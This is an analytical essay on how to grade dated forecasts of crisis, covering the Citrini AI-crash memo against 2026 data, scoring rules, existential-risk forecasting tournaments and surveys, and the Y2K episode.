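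The memo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much AI investment would offset lost consumption. Labour's share of GDP falls by 10 percentage points, and that income goes to the owners of capital. If workers would have spent 90 cents of each of those dollars and owners spend 40 cents, consumption falls by 5% of GDP, or about $1.6 trillion a year. In the memo, the biggest technology companies spend $600 billion to $800 billion a year on data centres. Citadel Securities put AI investment at $650 billion in February 2026, so the increase is at most $150 billion, less than a tenth of the lost consumption.

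Under Citrini's assumptions, demand could therefore fall, but GDP would fall with it. The memo has GDP shrinking in 2027, which is compatible with surging productivity. If output per hour rises 8% while total hours fall 10%, output drops by about 3%. But the memo's claim that in 2028 "the output is still there" doesn't fit with a fall in GDP. Citadel Securities is right about Ghost GDP, but its objection doesn't rule out the recession.

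Krugman agrees that people who lose their jobs to AI will spend less, but he argues that AI also lowers prices, which leaves everyone else with more to spend. He can't think of a case in which technology caused a financial crisis by destroying an industry. Streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years without causing one, and the 1990s technology boom caused a recession only when it ended. He allows one exception, which is that if the losers had large debts, they might have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, but he sees no evidence of that.

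The main disagreement is about debt, because in the second half of Citrini's chain of events, people and companies can no longer pay what they owe. The memo gives reasons to worry about software loans, and households with big mortgages would have to cut their spending sharply. But the memo doesn't show that the people most exposed to AI owe enough for their losses to outweigh everyone else's gains. Van Geelen told the podcast that Citrini's staff aren't really private credit analysts, and that his base case is that the damage stays contained.

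The remaining objection is that the government would step in. Citadel Securities expects democracies facing mass job losses to respond with regulation and public money. In the memo, Congress is still arguing about payments to displaced workers a year into the recession. That seems too slow, given how readily the government ran deficits of 15% during the pandemic, which the memo mentions. Citrini answers that pandemic aid was temporary, whereas these workers might need support permanently, and that the two parties would fight over who should pay. Van Geelen adds that a plan is still needed, even if people trust the government to cope.

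Citrini also makes a milder claim, that workers can miss out on the gains from new machines for a long time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the "Engels' pause", a period in early industrial Britain when output per person grew while wages stagnated. Robert Allen, the economist who named it, thinks something similar began in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s. This supports the milder claim but not a crash in 2028, because the harm from a pause lasting fifty years builds slowly.

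### Grading the checks for 2026

The memo has enough dates for readers to test the early part of the chain:

| In the memo, during 2026 | Evidence by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs caused by AI begin early in the year | Some companies blamed AI for job cuts, but the national effect was small | Partly met |
| The overall unemployment rate stays calm | 4.0% in November | Met, but ordinary growth would give the same result |
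| Pay rises more slowly than prices for most of the year | Over 12 months, pay rose 3% and prices rose 3.7% | Probably met |
| Demand for office workers collapses while manual work holds up | In November, most of the losses were in leisure, transport, government and retail | Not supported |

The jobs figures are from *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). The unemployment rate fell from 4.28% earlier in the year, when Citadel Securities replied to the memo, partly because the labour force shrank by 1 million in twelve months. Some of the people who left may have lost their jobs to AI and given up looking, in which case the unemployment rate would not count them. But even if all 1 million were counted as unemployed, the rate would be only about 4.6%.

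U.S. employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. Brown's *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) also shows declines in February and July. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. Citrini's crisis involves falling interest rates and the threat of falling prices, so this slowdown looks different from the one in the scenario.

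The pattern across industries doesn't match the memo either. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, while manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by investment in AI. Subtracting the industries Rainey lists from the private total leaves a gain of about 18,000 jobs in the rest of the private sector. That remainder includes finance, software and consulting, where the memo suggests losses would come first, though a single month is weak evidence.

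Predictions about layoffs are harder to check because employers choose what to blame for them. Desmarais notes in *AI doomsday?* that Amazon, Expedia and Pinterest announced AI-related job cuts in January 2026, but that experts found it difficult to tell whether AI was responsible. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that in July Peter McCrory, who leads Anthropic's economic research, saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market.

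For the scenario to come true, unemployment would have to rise from 4.0% to 10.2%. In a labour force of about 170 million, that means roughly 10.5 million more people out of work, about 190 times the number of layoffs that employers blamed on AI in 2025. The rate would have to rise by a third of a percentage point every month until June 2028.

A fuller grading would also include two other figures for October 2026: job openings below 5.5 million, and growth in new business at the software company ServiceNow slowing from 23% to 14%. These are more useful than Citrini's forecast of an S&P 500 near 8,000 that month, because someone who expected AI to make everyone richer would also have predicted a rising share index.

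Business adoption should be easier to judge in 2027. In the Citrini memo, the median American uses 400,000 tokens a day by March 2027, ten times as many as at the end of 2026. The median can be above zero only if at least half of all Americans use AI on a typical day, which a survey could check directly.

### Links that remain untested

The private credit link had some early support in February 2026. Blue Owl had restricted withdrawals, and its shares had fallen 30% since the start of the year. But a lender's share price shows what investors fear, and the memo requires borrowers to default. At the end of that month, van Geelen himself thought that private credit was "pretty much fine". The important dates for this link and the later ones are still to come:

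| Date in the memo | Event |
|---|---|
| By about February 2027 | The interest rate on ten-year government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2% |
| April 2027 | Moody's downgrades $18 billion of software companies' debt |
| By mid-2027 | Two consecutive quarters of falling GDP |
| Third quarter of 2027 | New unemployment claims reach 487,000, mostly from office workers |
| September 2027 | The software company Zendesk breaches the terms of a $5 billion loan |
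| November 2027 | Regulators tighten the rules for life insurers, and markets crash |
| June 2028 | Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and home values are down 11% in San Francisco |

The calm of 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the second half of the chain. Citrini also expects people's savings to delay the bad economic data, so normal figures in early 2027 wouldn't refute the memo. In the scenario, that delay ends in the third quarter of 2027. If unemployment claims are still normal then, the scenario will have failed on its own timetable.

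### The probability of the whole chain

Nobody can score the memo as published, because it gives no probability. Readers will credit Citrini with foreseeing the crisis if it comes, and otherwise Citrini can point out that it never predicted one and was "certain some of these scenarios won't materialize".

The chain itself gives a way to think about the odds. It has roughly six links: AI replaces office workers, spending falls, companies respond with more AI, private credit fails, mortgages fail, and government revenue shrinks too fast for a rescue. If each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Small changes in confidence matter a lot:

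| Chance of each link, given the ones before | Chance of all six |
|---|---|
| 95% | 74% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 60% | 5% |

A reader can therefore find every step believable and still be right to doubt the story. In the podcast, van Geelen put the scenario's probability at "maybe 10, 15 percent", which corresponds to about 70% for each step.

The words "given the ones before" are essential because the links have a common cause. Sceptics who multiply separate estimates can make almost any scenario look impossible. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI advances extremely fast, and that each link has a 95% chance of happening if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each link then has a 35.5% chance overall. Multiplying six of those gives 0.2%, but the true chance of all six is about 22%, nearly all of it from the case where AI advances extremely fast.

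Van Geelen's estimate of 10% to 15% is still hard to score because he didn't say what it covers. He also said this kind of disruption would take closer to 5 to 15 years, which means 2031 to 2041. If so, the estimate is hard to apply to the memo's date of June 2028, and most of the probability he assigns falls after that date.

Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on future events, wrote the resolution criterion that Citrini hadn't. Its contract pays out if at least three of these five things happen before July 2028:

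- unemployment rises above 10%
- the S&P 500 falls more than 30% from its level when the contract opened
- home values fall more than 10% in a year in any of six large cities
- labour's share of national income falls below 50%
- consumer prices are lower than a year earlier

The memo's scenario would narrowly pass this test. It meets the conditions on unemployment, home values and labour's share, but the S&P 500's 38% fall from 8,000 leaves it slightly less than 30% below its February 2026 level.

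Traders first put the chance at about 10%, then at more than 30% by late March. According to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026), the price was still 29% in June. That is about double van Geelen's own estimate, but the contract doesn't mention AI, so a crash caused by a war or a trade dispute could also meet three of its conditions. In November 2026, unemployment was six points below the contract's threshold, and inflation was nearly four points above its threshold. A contract that also required unemployment to rise more among office workers than among others would better test Citrini's idea.

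## How the cases compare and how to evaluate a dated forecast

The table sets out the main dated forecasts as they stand in December 2026.

| Forecast | Source of the date | Stated uncertainty | Measurable outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster's group, 1960: population approaches infinity on 13 November 2026 if past growth continues | Hyperbola fitted to population | ± 5.5 years | World population | Failed |
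| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine by the end of 2000 | Personal judgement | "More probable than not" | Whether such a machine exists | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Trend in computer hardware | He would "be surprised" otherwise | No agreed test | Open |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Trend in computing per dollar | None, but he bet on it | Written rules of the bet | Open |
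| Turchin, 2010: growing instability, with pressures peaking around 2020 | Social pressures and a 50-year cycle | "Likely" | Demonstrations and riots, chosen afterwards | Unrest rose; the peak is doubtful |
| Turchin, 2017: political violence above two thresholds by 2025 | The same theory | None | Deadly events and deaths per million | One threshold just met, the other very probably missed |
| World Economic Forum, 2024: radical disruption of elections in several economies | The report's two-year outlook | "May" | None | Didn't happen on that scale |
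| AI 2027: superintelligence by December 2027 | Trends in computing and coding, then AI speeding up research | Most likely year, with later medians | Test scores, revenue, valuations | Open, behind schedule |
| Citrini, 2026: a financial crisis by June 2028 | Chosen for the story | "Not a prediction"; later 10% to 15% | Unemployment, share prices, home values | Open |
| Pedersen, 2026: people can't make collective decisions about machines from July 2034 | Hyperbola fitted to a count of papers | A 95% interval, valid only if the curve is right | None for institutions | Open |
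| Sestak, 2026: more collapses in the 20 riskiest places than in the 20 safest by 2036 | A fixed ten-year window | None | A list of collapses | Open, and hard to get wrong |

Most of the precise dates come from data on subjects such as population, computer hardware or research papers, rather than on institutions. Turchin is a partial exception, since his index includes public debt and distrust of government.

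The forecasts also express uncertainty in different ways. Von Foerster's group and Pedersen assumed a curve and calculated how precisely the data determined the date. Good gave his personal degree of belief. The Forum's "may" and Citrini's disclaimer protect the forecaster from being proved wrong, whatever happens.

The forecasts that can be measured well are mostly about technology or the economy. Only Turchin, in 2017, and Sestak set numerical tests of a political outcome in advance. The clearest success in the table is Turchin's forecast that unrest would rise during the 2010s, which was one of the vaguer claims when he made it.

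### What one outcome can show

Suppose two people estimate the chance that banks will go a full working day without settling any transfers with one another before the end of 2028. One says 40% and the other says 5%. A common way to grade them is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

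| Outcome | Score for 40% | Score for 5% | Even odds between the two views become |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breakdown | 0.40² = 0.16 | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 39:61 |
| Breakdown | 0.60² = 0.36 | 0.95² = 0.9025 | 89:11 |

If the banks keep working, the first forecaster's score is 64 times the second's. That ratio overstates the evidence for the second forecaster's view, because both thought a quiet outcome more likely than not, the first at 60% and the second at 95%. Somebody who found the two views equally credible beforehand should now weigh them 0.60 to 0.95, or about 39:61. A breakdown would be much stronger evidence for the first forecaster's view, because the first forecaster thought it eight times as likely as the second did.

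The Brier score, where lower is better, works well over many forecasts. If the true chance is 40%, people who say 40% average 0.24 and people who say 5% average about 0.36. But on any single question, the person who says 5% gets the better score 60% of the time.

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty. One forecast can't establish that, and even twenty may not be enough. If each event has a 5% chance, the probability that none of the twenty happens is 36%. If each has a 1% chance, it is 82%. Someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely would therefore still give the 5% rate a probability of about 30% after none of the twenty happened. This calculation also assumes that the events are independent, which twenty AI-driven bank failures forecast for the same year would not be, because they would share most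 of their causes.

The Brier score also separates small probabilities poorly. If a breakdown happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998, although the first thought it ten times as likely. A logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, keeps that difference. It also penalizes overconfidence heavily, and a forecaster who gave zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

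### Scoring a range of dates

A forecast with a single deadline can score well even if the forecaster misjudged the timing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, November 2025), a report on an expert survey, found that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026. The 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, which is respectable. But if the experts had spread their 60% evenly over the fifteen years, they would have given only a 4% chance of it happening in the first year.

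To grade the timing, a forecaster can state the chance of a breakdown by the end of each year. The grader works out a Brier score for each of those statements and adds them up, which gives the ranked probability score. Here are three invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | By 2027 | By 2028 | By 2029 | By 2030 | By 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in 2028 | 10% | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
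| Spread out | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Sceptical | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |

Their total scores depend on when the breakdown comes:

| Forecaster | Breakdown in 2028 | Breakdown in 2030 | None by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in 2028 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 2.67 |
| Spread out | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Sceptical | 3.73 | 1.83 | 0.01 |

The first forecaster scores very well if the breakdown comes in 2028 and loses a moderate amount if it comes two years late. That is fairer than grading only the year in the headline, which would treat a two-year miss the same as a complete miss. Grading can also start early, because each year's part of the score is final when the year ends.

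The distribution has to include the chance that the breakdown never happens, which forecasters often leave out of the headline date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. But those figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying each probability by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% some years after 2050. These results are approximate because each original figure is a median of different people's answers.

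### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts on particular dangers and half were superforecasters, who have strong records on short-term political and economic questions. They worked through four stages, first alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for explaining their forecasts well.

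Nobody can wait until 2100 to pay a forecaster. For questions beyond 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will forecast. The median estimates for AI, as reported by Hadshar, were:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
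| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument hardly moved either group. They suggest that people look for evidence confirming their beliefs when events are unlikely to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how worried the others were.

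Waiting won't settle the argument soon either. Someone might start out thinking the two groups' forecasts for 2030 are equally likely to be right. If no AI catastrophe happens by then, those odds will move only to 50.1:49.9 in favor of the lower forecast. For the groups' 2100 forecasts, even a century without a catastrophe would move the odds only to 53:47.

The two groups also don't seem to disagree mainly about whether advanced AI is coming. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

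People with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the danger, but this is weak evidence that the danger is low. The superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar points out that they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. Reciprocal scoring also penalises a forecaster who is right about the future and knows that nobody agrees.

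### Whether short-run accuracy helps

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared forecasters' accuracy on these questions with their views on long-term dangers and found that all the correlations were close to zero. Accuracy on questions about the next three years therefore gave no reason to prefer either 0.38% or 3% as the chance of extinction.

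That result is less conclusive than it sounds, because the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. With so little variation in accuracy, a correlation with long-term beliefs would be hard to detect. More questions close in 2030 and will allow a better test.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four AI tests, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in clean hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air.

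Individual participants, including the experts, were no more accurate than if they had simply assumed that nothing would change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, and always forecasting no breakdown would likewise be accurate until one happened.

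The AI Digest survey for 2025 asked 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting rapid progress, to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI compared the median answers with what happened:

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
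| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, except for Cybench. The forecasts of AI revenue and public concern were much worse. AI companies earned nearly twice as much as expected, while the public worried less than a third as much as expected. The starting revenue figure was a few months old, which explains some of the revenue error but not most of it. People who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as everyone else, so this survey can't show whose longer-term forecast is right either.

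Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same split in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story about the years to 2026. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to become agents and the cost of training to pass $100 million. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological blocs, and has since said that he was mostly wrong about the propaganda. Nardo argues that people can forecast technology by extending a straight line on a graph, but have no such line for politics. Forecasts of institutional breakdown require predicting politics.

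### Surveys and markets in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public several times a year. Its 2026 surveys include one of the few measurable questions about AI and political institutions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten will be authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least five will be. The index provides an independent, numerical way to settle the forecast, but a country that declined on it over fourteen years would show gradual erosion rather than sudden breakdown.

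The same survey repeated the tournament's question about catastrophes. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, those figures become 1%, 5% and 10%. Separate answers are useful because people should know roughly which condition applies by 2030, long before they know whether the catastrophe will happen.

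A broader definition of catastrophe can produce a much more alarming number. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports on MIT researchers' survey of 272 experts. The survey's definition included any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilisation-scale damage" to democracy or privacy. The experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of 24 types of risk. Killing a tenth of humanity would mean over 800 million deaths, so the two surveys don't contradict each other. The financial threshold is fairly low. In the LEAP survey, experts gave a one-in-four chance that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $93 billion a year by 2031 if AI progress is rapid. At that level, ordinary fraud in one country could almost count as a catastrophe. Nobody could determine with certainty whether damage to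 democracy was "civilisation-scale".

The outcome of a LEAP question on government action also depended on its wording. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. The institute was right to apply its rule as written, although many people would have called the forecast correct.

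Prediction markets offer far more data than panels do. *The knowability of the future* examines about a million market contracts with known outcomes, which ran for hours to years. On the whole, events priced at a given probability happened about that often. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) adds that forecasts were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas. Accurate prices on elections and share indexes don't show that a market can accurately price an event as rare as the collapse of a state.

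AI may soon make such forecasts easy to produce. Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote AI 2027, writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. He thinks researchers next need to learn how quickly that skill fades on less ordinary ones, such as how one event would change the chance of another. AI forecasters could at least give every dated warning a probability on the day it appears.

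### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s, many people predicted that computers would fail worldwide on 1 January 2000 and severely damage the economy, and some expected civilisation to end. This episode is one of the best cases for studying a warning that may have prevented what it predicted, because the date was fixed, the repairs were expensive and some countries did very little.

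The United States spent about $100 billion preparing for Y2K, of which the federal government spent about $8.5 billion. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* puts the world total between $300 billion and $500 billion. Very little went wrong afterwards. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists hundreds of mostly minor faults, including delayed Medicare payments, some double-billed credit cards, a degraded spy satellite system and an outage at the Hong Kong futures exchange. The committee concluded that the spending had been necessary. Bruce McConnell, who directed the international coordination centre, said that millions of workers had "averted that crisis" (USINFO, 2000).

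The economist John Quiggin disagreed. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he noted that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and that the country repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe and poorer countries did almost nothing. British advisers told travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw embassy staff from some countries. None of these places had serious trouble.

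Defenders of the repairs gave several explanations for why countries that had done less, or started late, also had few failures. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries and eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. The Senate committee added that latecomers had copied American tools and experience, that multinational companies had prepared their host countries, and that many organisations had set their clocks back. Quiggin found the first explanation absurd for Italy, which had computers everywhere. He also asked why Australia hadn't waited and copied too if copying was so effective.

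A quiet new year was stronger evidence that the danger had been exaggerated in countries that made few repairs than in countries that made many, as an invented example shows. Suppose somebody initially thinks the danger was equally likely to be real or exaggerated. If it was exaggerated, a quiet new year was 99% likely anywhere. If it was real, a quiet new year was 90% likely in a country that made thorough repairs and 20% likely in one that made none.

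| Country that stayed quiet | Odds of real to exaggerated afterwards |
|---|---|
| Made thorough repairs | 48:52 |
| Made none | 17:83 |

Calm in the United States is therefore almost no evidence, while calm in an unprepared country is strong evidence. Italy falls somewhere in between because it repaired its critical systems.

The warnings had also failed some early checks. Forecasters had named 1 January and 9 September 1999 as dangerous dates, and both passed quietly. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of all failures to happen during 1999, which implied slightly less than twice as many in 2000. No critical system failed in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. By the last quarter of 1999, when most of the money had already been spent, estimates of the failure rate for chips built into machinery had fallen from 2–3% to 0.001%.

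Quiggin seems right about most of the spending. But his evidence supports repairing critical systems and fixing the rest when they fail, as Italy more or less did, rather than doing nothing. The defect was real, since over 70% of American companies surveyed before the new year said they had already had a date-related fault. The same surveys suggest most of these faults were easy to fix.

Quiggin also explains why so few people objected at the time. Managers who skipped repairs risked blame and lawsuits if anything failed, while those who overspent risked almost nothing, because people would credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. The same bias could affect any warning about AI, so the countries, companies or platforms that ignored the warning are especially worth studying.

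### A procedure for dated forecasts

Someone who wants to evaluate a dated forecast, or make a good one, can take these steps:

1. Define the breakdown, including how sudden and how large it must be.
2. Write the resolution criterion and name a judge.
3. State a probability for each year and for no breakdown at all.
4. Compare the total with a base rate.
5. Register intermediate predictions.
6. Keep the original forecast and score every revision.
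7. Count the forecasts that everyone has forgotten.

Take the fear behind the 2024 warnings, that AI-generated falsehoods could wreck a national election. "Wreck" needs a definition, and annulment by a court will do. A usable question would be:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030, will the highest competent court in a Council of Europe country annul a nationwide election in a published ruling that gives a specific piece of AI-generated content as a reason?

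Romania's 2024 ruling would not have counted, because the court mentioned AI without identifying any AI-generated content. The answer to the question depends on what a court writes, and courts can be wrong about whether AI was involved or changed any votes. The question also doesn't cover an election that is widely distrusted but that no court annuls, which would need a separate question.

The judge could be a named election lawyer, with a deputy, who must decide from the ruling's text by 31 March 2031. Forecasting questions commonly name a person, and one in the 2022 tournament depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030. LEAP's AGI question relies on a majority of its own panel instead, which can be confusing because panellists have to predict each other's opinions. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*,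 the institute revised an early report over an error involving a question of this type. A question also needs a rule for what happens if its source disappears. The AI Digest survey included a question about OpenAI's rating of its models' powers of persuasion, and OpenAI abolished that category during the year.

The Venice Commission's report on annulments mentions Ukraine in 2004 and Austria in 2016. Adding Romania gives a base rate of at least three annulled presidential elections in 23 years, or 0.13 a year, which implies about a 41% chance of another in four years. None of the three rulings named any AI-generated content. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next ruling will is 1 in 5, or 1 in 3 if only Romania counts because the earlier cases predate convincing AI fakes. Multiplying these chances by 41% gives a rough starting estimate of about 8% to 14% for the whole question. Laplace's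 rule tends to overestimate the chance of things that have never happened, but a forecast as high as 60% should still come with an explanation of why it differs from this estimate.

A forecaster who settles on 12% could state 3% by the end of 2027, 6% by 2028, 9% by 2029 and 12% by 2030, leaving an 88% chance of no such ruling by then.

An intermediate prediction helps only if it is much more likely to come true when the breakdown is coming than when it isn't. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to find questions closing by 2030 that would most change their minds. Estimates of existential catastrophe averaged 20% in one group and 0.12% in the other. For the election forecast, one such question could be whether a court will annul a local election over AI content by the end of 2028. Suppose the forecaster thinks this is 50% likely if a national annulment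 is coming by 2030 and 10% likely otherwise. A local annulment should then raise the 12% estimate to about 41%, and the absence of one should lower it to 7%. Writing these numbers down in advance makes it harder to explain away the result.

Revisions should add to the record without replacing it. Suppose someone gives an annulment a 60% chance for three years and a 2% chance for the final year, and it doesn't happen. Scoring only the last forecast gives 0.0004, which is nearly perfect. Weighting each forecast by how long it stood gives 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 a constant forecast of 50% would get. LEAP handles revisions well by comparing the same people's answers over time. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice raised their estimates of AI's impact, and the superforecasters' average moved about twice as far as the experts'.

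The last step is the hardest because people remember correct forecasts better than failed ones. Few now recall the warnings about 9 September 1999. A fair record needs either a list compiled before the outcomes were known, such as the tournament's 172 questions, or a search for everything the same forecasters or publication predicted for the same period. For the election question, that would mean collecting the other warnings about elections from 2027 to 2030 as they appear, because some people will later prefer not to mention theirs.

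### When to act on an untested warning

People often have to decide before a forecast can be scored. Fortunately they don't always need to know whose probability is right. Return to the two forecasters who gave a banking breakdown 40% and 5%. Suppose it would cost $1 trillion, and a backup payments system would halve the chance of it. The backup is worth buying if

cost < probability × 0.5 × $1 trillion.

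A precaution that could prevent a $500 billion loss is worth up to $25 billion to a forecaster who puts the chance of that loss at 5%, and up to $200 billion to one who puts it at 40%. If the precaution costs $2 billion, both should want it, as should anyone who puts the chance above 0.4%. If it costs $50 billion, their disagreement matters, because buying it makes sense only if the chance is above 10%.

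The tournament participants reasoned in a similar way. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Yet both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, probably because they thought few people were working on the problem. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters divided $50 billion from scratch and gave more to nuclear weapons than to AI.

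Acting on a small probability makes most sense when the loss would be hard to reverse, waiting would leave too little time to prepare, and the safeguard works whenever the trouble comes. A backup payments system would also help after a flood or a cyberattack, so the case for buying one doesn't depend on the 2028 forecast. Stopping all AI use in banks for that one year would be expensive, and its benefit would depend on the date being right.

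The same arithmetic can justify almost any expense if someone imagines a large enough loss. A buyer should therefore ask for evidence that the safeguard reduces the risk, and compare that reduction with what the money could do about other dangers. Quiggin warns against trying to eliminate a doubtful risk, as many organisations tried to do before 2000. For a bank worried about AI, his approach would mean protecting the few systems that must never stop, watching the others, and repairing them if they fail.
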